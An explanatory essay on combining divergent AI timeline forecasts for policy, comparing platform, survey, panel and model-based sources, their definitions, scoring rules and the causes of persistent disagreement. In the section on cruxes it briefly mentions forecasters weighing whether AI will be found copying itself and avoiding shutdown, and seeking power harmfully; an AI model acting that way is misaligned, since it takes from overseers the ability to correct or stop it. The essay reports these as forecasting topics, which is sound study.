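# Combining conflicting AI forecasts into one input for policy

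## The sources of AI forecasts and how far apart they are

Forecast aggregation combines several predictions into one. Weather services and central banks rely on it, and statisticians have compared formulas for it since the 1960s. Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to combine than weather forecasts. Forecasters disagree by decades about when very capable systems will arrive, they often have different events in mind, and the largest questions have no past outcomes to check their predictions against. Governments still need an answer, since a power grid or a regulator takes years to build.

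Forecasts differ widely on when AI will match human professionals. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In mid-2026, the middle estimate for the first "general AI system" on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was November 2030. The experts polled for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050. Part of the gap exists because the three forecasts concern different events. The rest comes from who answers and how each source (any group or method that issues a forecast) arrives at a date.

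### How each kind of source makes its number

A prediction platform is a site that publishes a combined figure from many people's forecasts or trades on a question. Anyone can open an account on Metaculus, and about 1,900 people had answered its question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition, by mid-2026. They are volunteers, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, suggests that they are unusually keen on AI. The site rewards accuracy with points and, in some tournaments, prize money. To combine forecasts, it uses only each person's latest one, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. For a question about a date, it then takes the weighted average of everyone's probabilities.

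Because of that weighting, the published date mostly reflects the forecasters who updated recently. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 200 entries carry about nine-tenths of the weight. The date can move quickly. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the crowd gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. A few months later, the date for a 50% chance was 2030.

On Manifold and Kalshi, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as the forecast, so a Kalshi contract that pays $1 and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Kalshi uses real money, while Manifold uses play money. One Manifold user set up a separate market for each coming year on whether AGI will have arrived by then, so together the prices give the probability of AGI by each year.

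Some participants in prediction markets and forecasting tournaments are now AI systems. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a startup founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026 (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). One can therefore buy a forecast directly from an AI system instead of relying on a crowd. This may not help much with forecasting the speed of AI progress, which the best AI forecasters have underestimated every year, just as the best humans have (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

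Surveys of AI researchers question people who have published at the leading AI conferences. They ask once and pay respondents, if at all, for taking part rather than for accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI was around mid-century in an early survey, 2061 in one published in 2018, and 2047 in the 2023 survey. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers forward-looking questions but did not ask for forecasts, and the 2023 figures remain the standard ones.

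In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked about timing in two ways. The fixed-years framing asked how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the fixed-probabilities framing asked by what year it would reach a given probability. The researchers also described the end point in two ways. Respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance only by 2116 that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. 80,000 Hours, like most people who look at this gap, finds it hard to explain, since occupations are bundles of tasks. Respondents may imagine that some jobs, such as the priesthood, will stay human for reasons unrelated to ability. They may also not have thought hard about the questions.

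*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that is meant to fix the weaknesses of such surveys. It began with 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. It also includes about 60 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments (mostly on short-range geopolitical questions), and roughly 1,400 members of the public. The same people answer a new survey every month, so the organisers can see individuals change their minds. Each question has resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding whether and when the event has happened, and pay depends partly on accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

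LEAP is probably the most careful of the expert sources, but fewer than one in ten of the people on the organisers' sampling lists joined. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers so that the panel resembles the lists in its observable characteristics, and the main results barely change. Reweighting cannot correct for traits the lists do not record, though, such as a stronger than average interest in where AI is going.

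Forecasts also come from named individuals. According to Murphy and colleagues' summary, the heads of the leading AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. These leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have products to sell and investors to please. Policymakers can still discount their forecasts too heavily. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found the leaders only a little too optimistic.

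Independent researchers also publish their own dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the medians of more than a dozen forecasters, most of them individuals, on one shared definition, although FutureSearch admits the definition is a stretch for some of them. Several forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and only one, Benjamin Todd, moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. These forecasts are not independent evidence, because the forecasters read and defer to one another. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based one of his key estimates partly on the judgement of two colleagues he respects.

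The same group produces the best-known model-based reports, meaning forecasts computed from an explicit model with stated inputs. Its model projects, among other things, how much AI speeds up programmers and when AI could replace them. The forecasters use their judgement to choose the inputs and then to adjust the output. For example, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. The forecasts also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. In November, after the evaluation group METR estimated how far AI was already accelerating work at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier Kokotajlo,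 the most bullish of them, had given that event a 50% chance before 2029.

### The headline figures side by side

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if no deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, if no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
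| Company leaders, in Murphy and colleagues | 2025 | Human-level or superhuman AI | 2026–2029 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |
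| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Same event and condition | Median 2050 |
| AI researchers, in 80,000 Hours | 2023 | AI does every task better or more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, same survey | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 |

The dates in the second column matter as much as those in the last. The researchers answered about three years before Lifland and his colleagues did, and much happened in AI in between.

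LEAP offers little support for the idea that closeness to the AI industry explains why some forecasts are early and others late. Differences between its industry experts, economists, computer scientists and policy researchers are small and rarely statistically significant. LEAP's experts also don't rule out what the company leaders expect. In 2025 the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most resemble the "rapid" scenario, the one closest to the leaders' claims. A forecast with a median of 2050 can still include a substantial chance of something much sooner, which a table of medians doesn't show.

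### Reading the figures

A probability can also be written as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% probability that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, or odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 80% becomes ln 4 ≈ 1.39, 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −1.39. A percentage point changes the log-odds more near the extremes. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. This fits the intuition that the second change takes much more evidence.

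Forecasters give dates as quantiles. The 25% quantile is the date by which the forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that the event has happened, and the median is the 50% quantile. For general AI, the Metaculus crowd's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles are March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036. The gap after the median is longer than the gap before it, as is usual for dates, because an event cannot come before today but can be delayed more or less indefinitely.

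"Median" can also refer to the expert in the middle when the organisers put all the experts' answers in order. LEAP's 2050 is a median in both senses, because it is the middle expert's halfway date. If the published quartiles of 2039 and 2065 follow the panel's usual practice, they describe the middle expert's own uncertainty and leave out how far the experts differ from each other. Murphy and colleagues found that such disagreement made up 51% of the total variation in forecasts across their first questions, so the full spread of expert opinion is a good deal wider than 2039–2065.

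A cumulative distribution gives, for each date, the probability that the event has happened by then. LEAP's dates assume that the event happens before 2100, so they need a small correction before anyone sets them beside the others. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does happen turns 25%, 50% and 75% into:

- 20% by 2039
- 40% by 2050
- 60% by 2065

The curve now crosses 50% at about 2057, not 2050. This is approximate, because multiplying two group medians does not give the exact group figure. Still, an official who copied "2050" into a briefing as the even-odds date would be about seven years too early.

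Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 20% on a hundred questions, about twenty of those events should occur. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found generally good calibration, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

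Scoring rules reward both qualities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and closer to zero is better. Alexander recounts that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, which it did. The 5% forecast earns a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90 and a logarithmic score of ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. A forecaster who had said 30% would have scored 0.49 and −1.2. The Brier score is never worse than 1, but the logarithmic score has no lower limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

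Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so reporting a higher or lower probability makes the expected score worse. LEAP ties its pay to rules of this kind. But it can pay only after a question resolves, so forecasters have a real incentive to be accurate about next December and almost none to be accurate about 2050.

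## Checking whether the forecasts answer the same question

Metaculus's forecast of November 2030 and LEAP's forecast of 2050 are for different events. An AI could meet Metaculus's criteria for general AI and still be unable to do most office jobs. Another could outperform nearly every lawyer and accountant but fail those criteria because it can't assemble a model car. The average of the two dates, 2040, is therefore not a forecast of any specific event.

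To find such mismatches, an analyst can write down the same facts about every source:

- the event, and the threshold it has to cross
- any limit on what the AI may cost
- who decides that the event has happened
- whether the AI has to be possible, on sale, in use or merely announced
- any condition attached to the forecast, and the date on which people made it

The analyst also needs to name the event that the policy depends on. A labour ministry planning retraining programmes might pick "AI can do most office work as well as a good employee". The analyst then has to convert each forecast into a forecast of that event or exclude it.

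Some forecasts can be converted to the ministry's question by arithmetic, for example when the only problem is that the forecast is conditional. Others give only a limit, because an event can't be more likely by any date than another event it requires. Machines that do every task better than people can also do most office work, so a forecaster who gives the "every task" event a 10% chance by 2027 should give the ministry's event at least 10%. When an event neither implies the ministry's event nor follows from it, the forecast should be left out, however famous it is.

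Differences in definition that look minor can move a forecast date by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. Cost limits also differ. LEAP's condition allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, while AI Impacts' condition requires it to be cheaper than people. An AI that does an accountant's work for three times an accountant's pay therefore meets only LEAP's condition.

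A forecast also depends on who judges the outcome. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That number depends on how cautious they expected Bostrom to be as well as on what they expected AI to be able to do.

| Question | What has to happen | Cost limit | Who decides | Possible, on sale or announced |
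|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Machines can do every task better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Nobody | Possible |
| AI Impacts, "full automation of labor" | For any occupation, machines could do it better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Nobody | Possible |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | A system passes a Turing test, a language test and SAT maths, and learns an Atari game | None | Metaculus | Announced |
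| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes a harder Turing test and two benchmarks, and assembles a model car | None | A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a committee of three | Announced |
| LEAP, AGI | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour | A majority of LEAP's panelists | On sale |
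| Kalshi, 2025 contract | OpenAI announces that it has created AGI | None | OpenAI | Announced |

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions behind AI Impacts' dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor. HLMI arrives when machines working without help can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. In both cases the researchers told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Respondents who gave a later date for full automation because of priests were not following the instructions.

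Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet respondents forecast full automation 69 years after HLMI. At 10% probability the gap was only ten years, from 2027 for HLMI to 2037 for full automation. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain the gap.

Earlier surveys also show a gap between forecasts for HLMI and full automation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey's forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years. In the 2022 survey, the 50% dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation.

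Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two groups' forecasts differ. They note that only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupation", or forecast adoption despite being told not to.

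The series of named occupations seems the most likely cause of the 69-year gap. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery will probably take "every occupation" literally, whereas "every task" is easy to read as "tasks in general". The disruption clause seems less likely, since respondents would need to expect a very long interruption of science to add that much. A survey that changed one of these features at a time could settle the question.

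The answer format also changes the forecast date. Respondents who named a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, or by about 2040. Those who named a probability for each year gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives a combined date of 2047.

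In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and merges the answers. He resampled the smaller occupations group until both groups counted equally, then took the median respondent's probability for each year. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He merged the answers because articles citing the survey often report only the tasks figure. Among the first 20 that Google Scholar listed, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the tasks figure, and the seventh gave both. A policymaker who knows the survey only through other people's work has therefore probably seen only the tasks date, which is the earlier of the two.

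The merged figure is a fair headline for the survey, but it isn't a good input for policy. If the two wordings describe one event, at least one of the two dates misstates what researchers believe. Merging them gives a date in between without finding out which one is wrong, and weighting them equally is itself a choice. The 2073 date also reflects other changes Adamczewski made to the analysis, chiefly the switch from averaging probabilities to taking the median, and he has very low confidence that this switch is an improvement. (With the original method, the 80% date for occupations is 2843.) He concedes that purists might call expert opinion on this question unstable rather than divided. That seems right, and an analyst who keeps the survey should probably enter it as a wide range.

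The survey's age is another reason for caution. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the 2023 answers are now three years old.

### Metaculus's two kinds of general AI

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* lists four criteria for "weakly general" AI. The system has to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, at the level of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It also has to score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, reach the 75th percentile on SAT maths from images of the exam pages, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms.

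The SAT criterion requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Training data drawn from much of the public web almost certainly includes more. Under a strict reading of this criterion, the question could stay open for years after AI can do everything on the list.

The criteria for "general" AI appear in full in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus question. One unified system has to do all of the following:

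- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level coding problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt

A committee of three can settle the question by majority vote, but so can a "confident credible statement" from the system's developers.

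These criteria fit most policy questions badly. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of platform questions from early 2025, identifies robotics as probably the limiting factor, so an AI that can do all purely intellectual work might arrive before the Metaculus date. Conversely, a system could pass every test and still be unable to replace remote workers. In January 2026 a commenter on Grilo (2025), *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, warned that the question might resolve because of a system that is clearly not a general intelligence, which would reward people who expect AGI early, or might never resolve because the criteria are ambiguous, which would reward people who expect it late.

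The wording has also changed. The copy of the question that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored in March 2026 no longer has the 75% minimum for each MMLU subject. This makes the criteria slightly easier to meet, so anyone who plots the Metaculus median from 2025 to 2026 is comparing answers to two versions of the question.

Even on one platform, the crowd's answers don't always fit together. In late October 2025 the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed these estimates:

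- weakly general AI in October 2027
- general AI in June 2033
- 32.8 months between weakly general AI and superintelligent AI

Adding 32.8 months to October 2027 gives July 2030, so superintelligence would arrive about three years before general AI. That makes little sense, because the Metaculus definition of superintelligence, which Grilo quotes, covers any task people could do in 2021, including cooking and professional sport. Such a system could surely assemble a model car. Medians don't add exactly, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for general AI. Still, forecasters seem to answer each question without checking it against the others.

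A forecast for one definition can't be converted into a forecast for another by adding a fixed number of years, because the gap between them changes. In October 2025 the crowd put general AI five years and eight months after weakly general AI. By mid-2026 the gap was three years and two months, with medians of November 2030 for general AI and September 2027 for weakly general AI.

### Removing the condition from LEAP's dates

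LEAP's AGI question is closer to what most policymakers care about, since it concerns professional work and sets a cost limit. But the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up describes the question inconsistently. The main text compares AI with a 90th-percentile employee. A footnote describes the event as AI beating "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, and leaves out the cost limit. Anyone who copies the footnote will describe a harder standard of skill than the one in the main text.

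The dates also assume that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives the experts a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057. Superforecasters also give 80%, and their conditional median is 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is 40%. Calculating when it reaches 50% would require their quartiles.

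Multiplying one group median by another can miss by ten points or more. Suppose there are three experts:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Unconditional chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the products is 50%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians can give a figure that is too high. The organisers hold the individual answers and could avoid the problem by converting each person's forecast before taking the median. Until they publish that figure, nothing more precise than "about 40% by 2050" is justified.

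Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 also assumes no deliberate slowdown. An official who thinks there is a 20% chance that a slowdown will delay this until 2028 or later would lower the range to 28–52%. But if the official is deciding whether to impose a slowdown, the original range is the right one to use, because it estimates the chance without a slowdown.

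### A vote share reported as a probability

Nobody can measure objectively whether "AGI exists", so LEAP's organisers settle the question using the panel's own later opinion. The 23% chance of "rapid" progress mentioned above is a published error that resulted from this method.

In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The organisers asked them what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert said 23% for "rapid". The organisers' white paper presented this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In November 2025, two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The organisers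 agreed and corrected the text, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid".

The two numbers can be far apart. Let p be the forecaster's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and b the share who would choose it anyway. The share the forecaster should expect is:

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

so p = (s − b) / (a − b). If panelists always judged correctly, a would be 100%, b would be 0%, and a 23% share would mean a 23% probability. With a = 90% and b = 10%, it means about 16%. With a = 85% and b = 20%, it means about 5%.

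In practice the formula can't correct the figure. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so the answers are likely a mixture of shares and probabilities. The phrase "best match" is also a problem. Panelists had to pick one of three scenarios, and even the slow one included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expected less progress than that had no accurate option to choose.

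The organisers sensibly chose this design so that they could score the panel's accuracy against a later vote. The readers suggested also asking for each person's own probability, which would add one question. Until LEAP does that, the 23% should stay out of any combined forecast.

The AGI question avoids the worst of this problem, because panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree AGI had arrived. It still measures whether experts recognise AGI, not whether it has arrived, and experts who argue over definitions may take years to agree. The organisers plan to run the panel until 2028, so for any later date the vote is hypothetical.

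### The AGI Timelines Dashboard

The AGI Timelines Dashboard, a website run by Goodheart Labs, averages forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one date, which was 2031 in early 2026. The date is easy to quote, but it combines forecasts of events that differ in almost every column of the table above.

One of the forecasts is Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on when an AI will pass a high-quality Turing test. Its creator described Manifold's criteria as a draft open to change. Some traders were unsure whether the last option, 2049, also covered later years, and one worried about losing everything if the answer was 2051. The market's prices partly reflect how traders resolve such doubts.

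A commenter on the same market noted that Manifold and Metaculus, once far apart, both pointed to 2030 "with different definitions though". The Metaculus event requires robotics and two benchmarks as well as a demanding Turing test. If two crowds give the same date for an easier event and a harder one, they disagree about how fast AI is progressing.

Kalshi's AGI contracts have depended on what OpenAI announces. *Forecasting AGI* reports that in early 2025, prices implied a 24% chance on Kalshi and a 27% chance on Polymarket, another prediction market, that OpenAI would announce AGI that year. Manifold traders gave a 14% chance that AGI would arrive that year. These are different events, because a company can announce AGI to attract attention or hold back for contractual reasons. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by profits of $100 billion. The average of the Kalshi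 and Manifold figures is 19%, which is not the probability of either event.

An average of forecasts for different events makes sense if each forecast is weighted by an official's probability that its event is the one that will matter for a policy. The average is then the chance that the relevant event will have happened by a given date. These weights depend on the policy. For the labour ministry, an OpenAI press release and a robot with a model car would both get a weight close to zero.

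The dashboard is better for tracking changes in forecasts than for estimating when AGI will arrive. If all its forecasts move a year earlier in the same month, something has probably happened in AI, even if the questions use different definitions of AGI.

### What remains after the definitions match

For the labour ministry, the Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi questions drop out, and the other sources survive only as lower limits. Every one of them describes something harder than doing most office work as well as a good employee:

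- The AI researchers of 2023 imply a chance of at least 50% by 2047, if the HLMI answers reflect their views.
- LEAP's experts imply at least 40% by 2050.
- Lifland and colleagues imply at least 35–65% before 2028, if nobody slows AI down on purpose.

So the ministry should expect its event earlier than the headline date of any of these sources that it trusts. It can learn this without any new forecasting.

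The same reasoning shows that different definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. An AI that could automate all white-collar work would come close to meeting LEAP's standard, which requires 90% of non-physical tasks. Anyone who gives full white-collar automation about an even chance before 2028 should therefore expect LEAP's AGI fairly soon afterwards, but LEAP's median expert gives it a 20% chance by 2039. Other differences in wording could delay LEAP's event, because a company might keep the system for its own use, the price might start above five times a salary, or the panel might be slow to agree. These seem unlikely to add more than a decade. Lifland and colleagues also wrote six months later, with newer evidence, but most of the gap must be a real disagreement about AI.

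Groups have also disagreed while using the same definition. According to 80,000 Hours, superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's criteria. In early 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. That 21-year difference partly reflects what happened in AI between the two forecasts and partly who was forecasting. LEAP's forecasters all read the same wording in the same month, but Murphy and colleagues still attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts, which rewriting the questions won't remove.

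## Finding out why forecasters still disagree

Forecasters who answer the same question in the same month can still disagree, for four common reasons. Averaging many forecasts removes only some kinds of error, so an analyst should work out which reason applies before combining them.

| Cause | Test | What happens if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters have seen different evidence | Let them share it, then ask again | The forecasts move together |
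| They start from different background assumptions, such as how fast the world usually changes | Ask which early events would change their minds, and by how much | They understand each other's arguments but hardly move |
| They read the same evidence differently for reasons unrelated to the outcome (noise) | Reword or repeat the question, and score many forecasts once the outcomes are known | Answers change with the wording, and errors scatter in both directions |
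| Selection or incentives favour one kind of answer | Compare participants with people who declined, and groups with different interests | Forecasts differ between these groups, and errors lean in one direction |

### Sharing the evidence

In theory, sharing forecasts can end a disagreement. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same probabilities, called priors, must end up with the same probabilities once their current figures are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the figures, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that their rationality must also be common knowledge.

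Suppose Ann and Ben both start at even odds on some event. Ann sees evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, so her odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Ben sees separate evidence that is half as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, so his odds become 1 to 2, or 33%. When they exchange these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was without hearing what it was. Both then multiply 4 by ½ and move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

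If Ben had instead started at odds of 1 to 100, the same exchange would leave Ann at 67% and Ben at odds of 2 to 100, about 2%. They would have shared everything and made no mistakes, yet her odds would still be 100 times his, because shared evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor. This is why critics of applying Aumann's theorem to real disputes focus on its assumption of identical priors.

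In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters forecast short-run and long-run threats to humanity and explained their reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants then debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

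A debate can also fail because people don't engage or don't understand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute checked for this in a smaller project in April and May 2023, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven "concerned" participants and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

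The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, and the concerned group's final odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments.

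The organisers found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, though it may have played some part. A commenter on the write-up pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

This kind of stubbornness is common outside AI too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

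### The search for cruxes

The participants also looked for cruxes, in this case questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift one or both groups' forecasts for 2100 as much as possible.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, or a similar evaluation group, would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Most sceptics found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. But the Forecasting Research Institute expects resolving one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair of participants.

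The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best ones were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups, so a government probably can't rely on benchmark scores to settle the argument about catastrophe.

Large cruxes are rare partly because of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's probability today already equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Take some invented numbers:

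| | Chance the crux happens | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't | Forecast today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 80% | 23% | 8% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

If the sceptics are right that the crux has a 10% chance, the concerned group will on average fall to 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 8% = 9.5%. If the concerned group is right, the sceptics will on average rise to about 0.8%. But if both groups had given the crux the same chance, neither would expect the gap to shrink on average. A useful crux therefore has to be something the two sides already disagree about, and each side's forecast on the main question has to depend heavily on it. The organisers similarly argue that if one question could settle most of a dispute, the two sides would already disagree less.

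### Whether the dispute is about timing

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. But the groups differed widely on when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

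The question changed to cover both a longer period and a longer list of harms, so nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from each change. The convergence therefore doesn't show that the groups agree about what will happen and disagree only about when. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over a thousand years, they would give about a 2.7% chance of such harm by 2100, more than 20 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. They expect either the danger to come late or most of the harm to fall short of catastrophe.

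The groups also gave similar chances, 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, counting only cognitive performance. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the chance of catastrophe given that it arrives is 20 / 88, or about 23%, for the concerned group and about 0.13% for the sceptics. Almost the whole gap between the groups therefore remains when both assume that this AI arrives.

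They disagree about how long AI will take to get from that level to far beyond human ability in every area. They also disagree about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

These disagreements reflect different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones have often gone extinct. They also put more trust in arguments with several logical steps. Another commenter suggested that this trust comes with their position, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it. Either way, the two groups had different priors, whereas Aumann's theorem assumes shared ones.

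The groups' agreement about the next thousand years is of little use for policy, because an official deciding what to fund before 2030 has to act on the years about which the groups disagree most.

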